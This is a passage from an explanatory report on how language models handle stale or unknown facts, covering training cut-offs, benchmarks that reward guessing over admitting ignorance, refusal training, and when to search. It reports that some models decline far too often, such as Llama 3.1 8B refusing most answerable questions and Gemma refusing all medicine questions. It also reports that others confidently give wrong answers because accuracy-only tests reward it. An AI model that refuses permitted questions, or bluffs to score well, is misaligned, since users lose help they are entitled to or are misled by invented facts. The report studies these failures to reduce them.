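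The results also apply only to widely reported news, since an average of about ten outlets had covered each story. When only one local newspaper reports a council election, enough text about it probably takes longer to appear on the web, so the effective cut-off for local news should be earlier.

Researchers who can read a model's word probabilities can estimate its training cut-off without asking it about the news. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave models openings such as "In 2019 there" and "In 2026 there", and recorded whether the next word was more likely to be "was" or a present or future form such as "is" or "will". They took the first year for which the past tense was no longer more likely as their estimate. Across 13 models without assistant training, the estimates missed the real cut-off by ten months on average, compared with 2.7 years for the method from *Dated Data*. However, the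 tense method gives one date for the whole model, so it can't show that the model's knowledge of a subject such as tax law is less current.

### Allowing for the time since training

A model can't recall an event from after its training, but it can estimate how likely an old fact is to have changed. Ignoring the chance that someone leaves a post and later returns,

confidence today = confidence at the cut-off × chance that the fact has not changed since.

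Suppose a model's training text ends in June 2025, and someone asks it in December 2026 to check who coaches a football club. At the cut-off, the model's confidence in the name was 98%. If coaches stay for two years on average and are equally likely to leave at any time, the chance that this coach is still there after 18 months is e^(−1.5/2), or 47%. The model's confidence should therefore fall to 46% (98% × 47%). If it was also 98% confident about the capital of France, that figure should barely change.

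This correction would improve the model's calibration on coaches, but it wouldn't show which of them have left. Details such as an expiring contract would help somewhat with that.

To make the correction, a model needs today's date, its own cut-off and the rate at which each kind of fact changes. Companies can supply the date in the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the conversation. Anthropic's *System Prompts* explains that Claude's website and mobile apps do this, but that these prompts don't apply to developers who use the model directly. Without a date, a model tends to act as if it were still the year its training text ended. It then makes no allowance for the time since training, and its confidence in the coach stays at 98%.

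A model may also state the right date without fully taking it into account. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained a small model with system prompts that stated the year, then tested it on prompts with 351 different years. When asked, it repeated the year correctly 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. The best of the other models tested, the largest Qwen3.5, used matching tenses in 53% of cases. The experiment tested grammar, so it doesn't show whether models also fail to update their confidence in old facts.

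Models are often wrong about their own cut-offs too. Pęzik and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b gave its cut-off as September 2021, nearly three years before the date the company states. September 2021 is GPT-3.5's cut-off, so the newer model may have learned the date from text about the older one. Such an error can make a model reject facts it could have learned. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a Google model that placed December 2024 in the future, although its documented cut-off was June 2025. Including both the cut-off and the current date in the system prompt would reduce this confusion.

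The third requirement is the easiest to meet from memory, because general knowledge covers how often elections take place or prices change. *Claude Opus 4.7*, an unofficial copy of a system prompt, includes an instruction not to rely on training, however confident the model is, for who holds a role, what something costs, whether a law still applies or what is newest in a category. Companies can also use the system prompt to correct a single fact. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the prompt for Claude 4.6 named Donald Trump as the current president of the United States. That works for a famous office, but no prompt could list every coach and mayor who has been replaced since training.

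In tests so far, models have varied widely in how often they flag such gaps themselves. When asked about news from after the last fall in their scores, models declined to answer between 13% of the questions (Gemma 3 4B) and 99% (GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The high rates are encouraging, but those questions asked about particular recent events, and many included the date. The medical questions are closer to the case of Pennsylvania's governor, because the model has usually learned an older answer. On these, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the superseded one 15% of the time, and "I don't know" only 2.5% of the time. GPT-4o, an older model, chose "I don't know" 37% of the time and the superseded recommendation 8% of the time, but chose the current one only 45% of the time.

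A model could attach a date to its answer instead of declining: "As of September 2022, the governor was Tom Wolf." The statement stays true after Wolf leaves office, and the reader can see from the date that it may be outdated. However, the model must have learned when the fact was true. When Guan and colleagues asked models what a guideline from a particular earlier year had recommended, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as on the current guideline. A model may therefore attach the wrong date to an outdated fact, for example by presenting an old recommendation as a recent one.

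## Getting a model to say that it does not know

A model may answer a question even when its internal activity shows that it doesn't recognise the name, as the Bielik models almost always did. One cause is that models learn to imitate text in which people seldom say that they don't know something. Later training could correct this habit by rewarding models for admitting ignorance, but according to Kalai and colleagues, the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing instead.

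### Why guessing pays

Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's chance of being right is p, guessing earns p points on average and declining to answer earns none, so guessing scores better on average whenever p is above zero.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both can answer 60 correctly, and the other 40 are like the question about the organist, where a guess has a 5% chance of being right. One model declines to answer those 40 and scores 60 with no errors. The other guesses, gets two right and 38 wrong, and scores 62, so a leaderboard would rank it higher.

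Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. A made-up answer may still score higher than "I don't know" there, because the grading instructions suggest 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains invented facts, but only 3 or 4 for one that doesn't help the user.

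Test scores affect how models behave because developers use them to choose training data, training methods and the version to release. A 2026 paper in *Nature* that develops the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA:

| Share of questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
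| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini made nearly four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would prefer it. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was lower because it declined to answer more often, not because it had learned less. When the instructions told both models always to answer, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

This shows that common tests favour guessing, but not how much those tests contribute to guessing in real models. GPT-5-mini shows that a company can train a model to often decline to answer while those tests are in use.

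### Putting a price on errors

A test can discourage guessing by taking away points for wrong answers. If an error costs L points, a guess earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L,

which is above zero only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). The penalty therefore sets a threshold for answering:

| Cost of an error | Answer only if the chance of being right is above | Average score at 5% | At 60% | At 95% |
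|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.80 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.50 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Some school exams have long penalized wrong answers, and so have earlier tests of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues propose adding penalties to the main tests that developers already compete on, and stating the penalty in each question so that a model can adjust to it. A well-behaved model would answer more questions when the penalty is small and fewer when it is large. Researchers could check this by counting right and wrong answers at each confidence threshold, without asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage. A model could also stay above the threshold by being less specific, such as by answering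 "sometime in autumn" instead of "30 September".

The *Nature* paper tried this on four leading models from late 2025 or earlier, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. It also tested a simple way to reduce errors. The model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined if they didn't. The paper reports scores with and without a one-point penalty, from which the approximate shares follow:

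| Before → after the agreement check | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors in three of the models and a third in Claude Opus 4.5. But it lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer competing on accuracy would have reason to leave it out. With a penalty of one point per error, all four models scored higher with the check.

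Stating the scoring rule in the question also changed the models' behaviour. With a one-point penalty for errors, it raised GPT-5's average score without the agreement check from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models declined more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75%, but the negative scores mean that fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right.

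People who use chatbots rarely say how serious an error would be, so the model has to infer this from the request. For example, an invented weight limit for a lift usually matters more than an invented expansion of an acronym. A test that states the penalty for a wrong answer doesn't measure this ability.

### Training a model to decline

Developers can also train a model directly on questions it can't answer, with "I don't know" as the correct reply. This refusal training dates to at least 2023, when Zhang and colleagues published R-Tuning. Gekhman and colleagues tried a version of it on PaLM 2-S after sorting the model's knowledge into categories.

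They built a training set in which half the questions were known to the model and half were Unknown, meaning that none of its 170 answers had been right. One copy of the model trained on the correct answers to all of them. For another copy, the researchers replaced the answers to the Unknown questions with "I don't know". On new questions, the two copies did as follows:

| Per 100 new questions (rounded) | Right | Wrong | Declined |
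|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the correct answers | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| Trained to decline Unknown questions | 36 | 22 | 41 |

The second copy gave about 35 fewer wrong answers and about 7 fewer right answers per 100 questions. If it had declined 41% of the questions at random, it would have lost about 18 right answers. It had therefore learned to recognise many of the questions it would get wrong, including ones not in its training set.

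The labels are right only for the model that produced them. A stronger model may be able to answer a question that PaLM 2-S can't, and training it on the PaLM 2-S labels would teach it to decline questions it can answer. Each new model therefore needs its own labels, which take a lot of computation to produce. Gekhman and colleagues ran their model more than 15 million times to sort their questions.

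Refusal training also fixes how confident the model must be before it answers, although a user writing a quiz and a user checking a drug dose need different thresholds. An alternative is to train the model to state its confidence accurately, as Xie and colleagues did with Qwen3-4B, and let the user decide. But a well-calibrated model can still make false statements. As the *Nature* paper points out, a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Its low confidence helps only if users take it into account or a program withholds the answers.

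### What new facts do to old ones

Developers could try to teach a model the facts it lacks instead of teaching it to decline, but too much of this training can make it less accurate on new questions. The copy that trained on the correct answers got 43.0% of new questions right when the researchers stopped training at the best point, after five to ten passes through the training set. After 50 passes, it had memorised the whole set, and its accuracy on new questions had dropped to 38.8%.

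Gekhman and colleagues traced the damage to the Unknown facts. The model learned these much more slowly than the facts it already knew, so training that stopped early did little harm. Across many training runs, they could predict the accuracy on new questions quite well with

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model answers correctly, and U is the same for Unknown facts. If the set is half known and half Unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should reach about 40.6%. Learning the Unknown half as well should lower this to about 36.4%.

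The damage was greatest when the training set contained only Unknown facts. Accuracy on new HighlyKnown questions, which the original model had answered reliably, was 95.6% after a short training run and 55.8% after 50 passes. The harm also spread to other subjects. For example, training on the locations of unfamiliar places could cause errors about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support.

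Later experiments point to a different main cause. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* repeated the training with small Qwen and Llama models, then replaced the real facts with invented ones. Some were about invented names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", which sounds like a city, and others were about random codes such as "Loc_fcfb42". If the model only learned a habit of guessing, both kinds of invented fact should do similar harm, because both teach it to answer questions about things it has never encountered.

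After the model learned about invented places with realistic names, such as that Bergadena is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. It made more of these mistakes as the number of invented places grew, but even a million facts about random codes caused almost no errors. The new facts seem to overwrite old ones that the model stores in a similar way. The result for random codes also counts against the idea that the model runs out of room, since a million codes should take up room too.

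That experiment measured only whether the model forgot answers it used to give correctly, so training could still encourage the model to guess when it had never known the answer.

The same paper tested two remedies. The figures are for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Training method | New facts learned | Known facts outside the training set still answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95% | 78% |
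| Changing only the attention layers | 1% | 93% |
| Self-distillation | Almost as many as with ordinary training | 91% |
| Ordinary training without new facts | – | 96% |

Changing only the attention layers, which move information between words, let the model learn the task's format but almost none of the new facts. Self-distillation penalises the model when its predictions move too far from those of an earlier copy. With this method, the model kept most of its old knowledge while learning the new facts. Both methods also reduced forgetting when the model trained on ordinary instructions, in which facts appear only incidentally.

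These remedies protect what a model knows but don't teach it to say that it does not know. Developers can also choose training examples that fit what the model already knows. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta did this for Llama 3.

### Declining too often

The Llama 3.1 models were unusually cautious, though the choice of training examples may not be the reason. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested them and ten other models that are now old. Part of the test consisted of questions about nearly 10,000 things that don't exist. The researchers recombined words from the names of real species and medicines to make names such as "Penapis lusitanica". They also had language models invent businesses (such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse), events and products, and discarded any name that a web search found.

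The right response to these is to decline or to say that the thing doesn't seem to exist. To see whether the models also declined questions they should be able to answer, Bang and colleagues asked 5,000 short questions about Wikipedia articles, which were almost certainly in the training text:

| | Accepted invented names | Declined Wikipedia questions | Wikipedia questions answered correctly | Wrong share of answers given |
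|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7% | 57% | 32% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 83% | 9% | 48% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 4% | 53% | 45% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 8% | 17% | 81% |

Llama 3.1 8B did very well on invented names, largely because it declined almost everything. It also declined 83% of the questions about real things, and nearly half of the answers it did give were wrong. Its result on invented names alone therefore overstates how well it separates questions it can answer from those it can't.

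The largest Llama model declined to answer more often as the articles became more obscure, while the share of errors among its answers stayed fairly constant. A model should do this if it can identify the questions it can't answer correctly. By contrast, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet made more errors on obscure articles.

A model can also pass the test for the wrong reason. Google's Gemma models declined every question about invented medicines because they declined questions about medicines in general. The type of name also made a large difference. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the recombined names of species and medicines but only 19% of the invented businesses, events and products. Latin species names follow strict patterns, so an invented one can look like the name of a real species that the model has barely encountered.

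### Scores in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a current test of both knowledge and restraint. Its questions cover business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The company, which compares AI models, publishes three scores for each one:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- **The net score** is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so an error costs one point and declining costs nothing.
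- **The hallucination rate** is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model didn't answer correctly.

As of 1 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so the model answered 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 10%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, was therefore 22 / (22 + 10), or 69%.

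Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. If a is its accuracy, its wrong answers make up 0.11 × (1 − a) of all questions, so

a − 0.11 × (1 − a) = 0.54,

which gives an accuracy of 0.65 / 1.11, or about 59%. About 5% of its answers were wrong, and it declined or only partly answered the other 37% (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding).

Writers use "hallucination rate" for at least three different measures, which give very different pictures of Fable:

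| Wrong answers as a share of | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 22% | 5% |
| Answers given, as in *HalluLens* | 24% | 7% |
| Questions not answered correctly, as in *AA-Omniscience* | 69% | 11% |

The 69% covers only the questions that Fable doesn't answer correctly. On those, it gives a wrong answer more than twice as often as it declines or answers in part. Overall, about three quarters of its answers are right.

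Fable gives about 9 more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones, so Carbon is the better model if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. With a penalty of 3 points per error, Fable would score about 2 and Carbon about 45, assuming the penalty didn't change how either model answered.

The best net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* has risen quickly, from 33 in a version from about April 2026 to 54 in the current one. The rise probably understates the progress, because the current version has dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores. The most accurate model in the April version was GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, with 57% right and a net score of 20. That implies 37% wrong answers and a hallucination rate of 86%.

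Models could in theory score higher by learning the published questions during training, so Artificial Analysis also uses unpublished ones. Across 86 models, the net scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points on average.

### Whether a model declines the right questions

A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model knows what it doesn't know. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, the model with the lowest rate, 1%, was MiniCPM5-1B, which is very small. Llama 3.1 8B got only 9% of the Wikipedia questions right, but its hallucination rate on them, by the same definition, was about 9%, lower than Carbon's. The two tests differ in difficulty, but the Llama model is clearly not the more reliable source.

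Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate in the November ranking, at 4%. Its net score was not among the top three, so it can't have been above 46. Together, these figures imply an accuracy of at most about 48%, so Argon declined or only partly answered at least half the questions. It may be very good at recognising what it doesn't know, or it may also be holding back many answers that it does know, and the rate can't distinguish these possibilities.

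One way to test whether a model declines the right questions is to make it answer them. The SimpleQA results for GPT-5-mini allow a rough version of this test. When the model was free to decline, 43% of the answers it gave were right. When it was instructed always to answer, it answered about 62 more questions per 100 but got only about 6 more right, so roughly 9% of the additional answers were right. GPT-5-mini had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. Its judgement was still far from perfect, since more than half of the answers it gave voluntarily were wrong.

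Carbon, too, almost certainly declined mainly questions that it would have got wrong, though the evidence is indirect. About 93% of the answers it gave were right. If it had declined questions at random, answering every question would have given it an accuracy of about 93% on the whole test. That is unlikely, because no model in the ranking had an accuracy above 68%.

Carbon could do this by noticing gaps in its own knowledge, or by recognising questions that are hard for any model. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models on questions that only one of them could answer. Repeating that comparison with Carbon would help to show which explanation is right.

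In all these tests, the model also has to supply an answer, whereas in a self-check it has to judge one. A model that has learned to decline to supply answers may still try to judge them, as GPT-5.4 Nano did. A good score on *AA-Omniscience* therefore doesn't show that a model will say "I don't know" when asked whether the organist was born in 1931.

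## When a model has to look the answer up

A model that declines to give the organist's year of birth avoids an error, but someone writing her obituary still needs the year. A model needs retrieval, which means fetching outside text for it to use, when checking its memory further can't supply the missing information and the user needs more than "I don't know."

### Answering, declining or searching

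A system that can search has three options, and the best one depends on what each outcome costs the user. Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs E and "I don't know" costs A. If the model's answer from memory has a probability p of being right, the expected costs are

answering from memory = (1 − p) × E

declining = A

searching = c + w × E + n × A.

Here c is the time and money the search takes, w is the chance that the system gives a wrong answer after searching, and n is the chance that it finds nothing useful and declines to answer. The system should choose the option with the lowest expected loss.

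Let a wrong answer cost 10, "I don't know" 4 and a search 0.5. With made-up but plausible probabilities, the rule gives different results for a famous person, an obscure one and a fact that may have changed:

| Question | p | w | n | Answering | Declining | Searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A famous composer's year of birth | 98% | 1% | 0% | **0.2** | 4 | 0.6 |
| The organist's year of birth | 5% | 5% | 35% | 9.5 | 4 | **2.4** |
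| A football club's coach, 18 months after the cut-off | 46% | 2% | 0% | 5.4 | 4 | **0.7** |

Whether the system should search for the organist's year of birth depends on whether anyone has put it online. If w stays at 5%, searching is better than declining as long as n is below 75%. If the search is almost certain to find nothing, the system should decline straight away. It should also decline in a pub quiz where the penalty for "I don't know" is only 1, because the penalty for searching would be 1.35.

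The coach is the riskiest case, because the system has to use the model's own estimate of p. A model that ignores the time since its training will put p at 98% instead of 46%, calculate an expected loss of 0.2 for answering, and give the old name without searching.

Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, give a similar rule without the option of declining, which is that a model should search when the expected improvement in its answer justifies the resources used. Low confidence alone is not a reason to search, since a search can't help when no website contains the answer. Searching can even make the answer worse, because retrieved text adds uncertainty when it is irrelevant, incomplete or contradictory (*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, 2026).

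### Searching when the subject is unpopular

*When Not to Trust Language Models*, the paper that introduced PopQA, also proposed an early rule for when to search. It set a threshold of Wikipedia page views for each kind of question, such as who directed a film. The system gave the model a paragraph from Wikipedia for questions below the threshold and had it answer from memory for those above.

The search was sometimes skipped because the paragraph it retrieved could do harm. The paragraph corrected GPT-3's answer on 17% of the questions but made a right answer wrong on another 10%. It contained the right answer in 88% of the cases where it helped and 14% of the cases where it did harm. GPT-3 answered about 34% of the questions correctly from memory and 41% with the paragraph. Choosing the better of the two answers for every question would have raised this to 51%.

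The best version of the system had GPT-3 write its own background passage for popular subjects and searched for the others. It answered 46.5% of questions correctly, 5.3 points more than treating all questions alike. The popularity threshold below which searching helped depended on the model. Small models needed to search almost every time, while GPT-3 searched for only 40% of questions with one of the search methods. Today's models have learned far more rare facts, so their thresholds should be lower still.

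A popularity threshold fails for obscure or recently changed facts about famous subjects. It would not trigger a search for a film star's primary school or for the new coach of a famous club. *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (2026) proposes estimating, from the model's internal activity, how often the training text stated a fact. This could help with the primary school but not with the coach, because thousands of pages in the training text may have named the previous coach.

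### Searching when the model is unsure

A system can also search when the model's confidence is low. FLARE (2023) and DRAGIN (2024) do this while the model is writing. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) compared 35 ways of deciding when to search, 27 of them standard measures of uncertainty. According to Sah and colleagues, the comparison showed that simple measures can compete with more elaborate systems.

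Sah and colleagues tested stated confidence on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 in July 2026. Each model gave a provisional answer and a confidence. If the confidence was below a threshold, the system fetched up to five passages and asked again. The researchers used 3,000 questions and scored the answers by how many words they shared with the right ones, with 1 as a perfect score:

| When the system searches | Score | Passages per question | Word fragments processed |
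|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.401 | 0 | 529 |
| Always | 0.467 | 5.0 | 1,202 |
| When confidence is low | 0.483 | 4.0 | 1,540 |
| Equally often, but on random questions | 0.459 | 3.9 | – |
| Only when it helps, judged afterwards | 0.523 | 4.0 | – |

Low confidence was only slightly better than chance at predicting whether a search would improve the answer, with an AUROC of 0.628. The system fetched 20% fewer passages than one that always searched, but it processed 28% more text because it first had to prompt the model for its confidence.

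The small lead over always searching may be partly luck. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 searched every time and still scored 0.015 higher than in the run where the system always searched, so skipping needless searches can't explain the difference. Only three of the 18 comparisons between the two approaches were statistically significant, and one of those favoured always searching.

The thresholds show that the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Sah and colleagues chose the thresholds on a separate set of questions, and the best setting for GPT-5.5 and Gemini was to search unless stated confidence was 100%. GPT-5.5's average confidence was 85%, but only 36% of its answers exactly matched the correct one. Exact matching rejects some correct answers that are worded differently, so the true gap is smaller.

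When a system uses a model's confidence to decide whether to search, errors in the model's self-check can lead to wrong decisions. For example, Qwen3-4B is overconfident, so a system that searched only when its confidence was below 0.9 would answer at least 15 of every 100 trivia questions wrongly without searching. The system would also be unlikely to search when the model has learned a misprint as fact, or when a governor has left office since training.

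### Models that decide for themselves

Developers can train a model to decide when to search. The Self-RAG system trains a model to write special markers that indicate whether it needs outside text, whether a passage is relevant and whether the passage supports the answer. Commercial chatbots also leave the decision to the model, and they differ greatly in how often they search.

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested several commercial models on 200 multiple-choice questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025 and 200 about general knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90 to 92% of the news questions and only 1% of the general knowledge questions, which is close to ideal. Both got 83% of the news questions right.

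Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions, although it got 38 of the 39 answers right when it did. On the 152 questions where it didn't search, it answered 42 correctly, got 20 wrong and chose "not enough information" for the other 90, so it often declined when it could have looked up the answer. The comparison with GPT-5 mini is slightly unfair, because Mistral was told to search only for current or obscure facts, an instruction GPT-5 mini didn't get because of a programming mistake, but Grok got the same instruction and still searched.

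Part of the good result came from the wording of the questions. More than half of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent", but only one general question did. GPT-5 mini and Grok searched for 98 to 99% of the news questions with such a cue and 77 to 82% of those without. Mistral searched for 34% of those with a cue and 2% of those without. A claim such as "Tom Wolf is the governor of Pennsylvania" has no cue to suggest that it may be out of date. Asking whether it is true today would probably prompt more searches.

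Searching too much is also a problem, mainly when a question has no answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) paired unanswerable questions, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?", with similar answerable ones. Across nine models, access to search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 56% to 69%, but it lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined to answer from 54% to 48%. It also doubled the computation used per correct response.

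More than half of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 61% to 28%. The other eight fell only from about 53% to 50%, so search harmed them less than the average suggests. In a test of six models, telling them that they could decline raised the share of correct refusals by ten points and lowered their accuracy on answerable questions by only 1.5 points.

Whether the models declined to answer depended heavily on what the search returned. They declined 89 to 99% of the time when every relevant document indicated that the question had no answer, but only 16 to 20% of the time when every relevant document seemed to support an answer. Documents indicating that there was no answer made up just 13 to 22% of the results for unanswerable questions, since people seldom publish a page saying that a fact, such as an organist's birth date, is unknown.

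Models may also search because they underestimate their own knowledge. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that a model relied on outside tools for questions it could answer without them. Unnecessary searches waste time and money but do less harm than failing to look up a fact the model never learned.

### Checking claims with and without search

The comparison of fact-checking methods by Vazhentsev and colleagues also measured what search adds to a check. They averaged the results over nine collections of claims and three small models:

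| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Asking a small model, from memory | 0.720 |
| INTRA, which reads a small model's internal activity | 0.733 |
| Asking a small model, with search results | 0.775 |
| Asking GPT-4.1, from memory | 0.840 |

GPT-4.1, working from memory, therefore beat much smaller models that could search. The study didn't test GPT-4.1 with search, so this result doesn't show that search is unnecessary for large models. The averages also combine common and rare subjects, so they can't show where search helps most.

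The results for single collections give a better idea. Two of the nine contain mainly long-tail subjects, and two contain claims that people wrote and fact-checkers judged:

| AUROC, from memory → with search | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (long-tail) | 0.728 → 0.728 | 0.64 → 0.76 |
| WildHallucinations (long-tail) | 0.738 → 0.710 | 0.64 → 0.70 |
| AVeriTeC (human-written) | 0.629 → 0.744 | 0.63 → 0.77 |
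| X-Fact (human-written, 25 languages) | 0.519 → 0.733 | 0.57 → 0.73 |

Search did not help Llama on the long-tail subjects. Its average gain came entirely from the two human-written collections, while Ministral improved on all four collections. The search supplied only five short excerpts for each claim, which may often have left out the detail in question. The gain on X-Fact may be overstated because the models often refused to judge claims in other languages from memory. Search results may also have included the published fact-checks.

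Checking with search took 0.95 seconds per claim, nearly four times as long as checking from memory. A biography with 30 claims would take about half a minute if the system checked them one after another. INTRA is much faster than either method and could serve as a first filter, but any false claims it passed would not be checked with search.

### Memory and search in the FACTS tests

The FACTS tests measure how well larger models answer questions from memory and with search. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) announced them in December 2025, and Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, give the details. These are five of the 15 models, all about a year old now:

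| Share of questions answered correctly | Memory test | Search test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 84% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 78% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 31% | 73% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16% | 68% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 16% | 67% |

The two tests use different questions, so the difference between the columns doesn't measure the benefit of search. The 2,104 memory questions ask for single facts that appear in Wikipedia, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. The researchers kept only questions that five open models had all failed to answer from memory. Most of the 1,884 search questions require several steps. One asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers, whom the model first has to identify.

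For one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, we can roughly compare scores with and without search on the same questions. Cheng and colleagues removed every search question the model could answer without searching, so its score from memory on the remaining questions was zero. With search, it scored 60%. The zero exaggerates the gain, since the model might get a few of them right from memory on another attempt, but most of the improvement must come from the search.

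The 15 models scored between 60% and 84% with search, a much narrower range than the 16% to 76% they scored from memory. A model that has learned few rare facts can still be good at finding them. GPT-5 mini declined to answer 68% of the memory questions, so it often held back when it didn't know the answer, and a system could run a search whenever the model declines.

Search also makes a model's answers more reliable. Of the answers Claude 4.5 Opus gave, 36% were right on the memory test and 88% on the search test, although the different questions again limit the comparison. All models used the same search engine and searched three to five times per question on average. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score but searched less than most.

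According to Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the search test and 35% fewer on the memory test.

### When no page has the answer

In the tests of chain-of-verification, the search-based chatbot Perplexity did better than self-checking on very rare people, but those people all had Wikipedia pages. Many of the things people ask chatbots about don't. Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *WildHallucinations*, collected 7,917 names from real conversations with chatbots, ranging from Nigeria to a driving school. About 52% of them had no Wikipedia page. (Vazhentsev and colleagues describe the collection as missing from Wikipedia altogether, but that is true of only about half.)

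The researchers asked 15 models, now old, to write a paragraph about each subject, then checked the claims against up to ten web pages. The models made more errors about subjects without a Wikipedia page. Search helped only a little. When the researchers turned it off in four models that normally used it, three made more errors and one, Perplexity's Sonar-Large, made fewer.

The scoring method explains part of this. Sonar-Large wrote about 41 claims per subject, and 85% of them were supported. Llama 3 70B, the model it was built on, wrote 30 from memory, and 87% of them were supported. Sonar-Large therefore gave about 35 supported claims and 6 unsupported ones, compared with 26 and 4 for Llama, so search produced more information with a similar error rate. The scoring method would also have counted a true claim as unsupported if Sonar-Large had found it on a page the researchers hadn't collected.

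*WildHallucinations* left out the subjects that are hardest to look up. Zhao, Goyal and colleagues removed every name that had more than one meaning or for which they found no usable web page. The organist would have been left out if nobody had written about her online. The results are therefore evidence about subjects that are obscure but documented, and search should do worse on the excluded ones.

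A search that finds nothing can also make a model discard a correct memory. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes questions about obscure history where every search failed and the system gave no answer, although the model without search might have been right. After a failed search, a better system would reconsider whether to answer from memory. With the values used above, it should answer if p is above 60% and decline otherwise.

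### When the page is about someone else

If the organist is called Michael Jordan, a search for her name will return thousands of pages about the basketball player. Adding her church and town to the query may find the right person, but only if the claim or the rest of the biography mentions them.

More searching doesn't resolve an ambiguity in the question itself. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues included questions such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state. The nine models held back from answering or asked for clarification on 28% of such questions without search, but on only 22% with it. Many pages cover each Georgia, so a search finds an answer to one of the possible questions.

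### When memory and the page disagree

Even when a system finds the right page, the model may ignore it and repeat what it learned in training. *When Not to Trust Language Models* cites earlier studies in which models did this. One remedy is to train the model on text with fewer facts to memorize. *Knowledgeless Language Models*, which trained models on text without names, also tested whether such models use evidence better.

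The system replaces each name in the question and in the retrieved text with a placeholder such as "PERSON184", and restores the names in the answer. The model has learned almost nothing about the people involved, so it has to rely on the text. In one test, models with 1.7 billion parameters could search Wikipedia before answering everyday questions:

| | Ordinary model | Model trained without names |
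|---|---|---|
| Searched | 41% | 56% |
| Answered correctly | 38% | 45% |
| Gave an unsupported answer | 22% | 13% |

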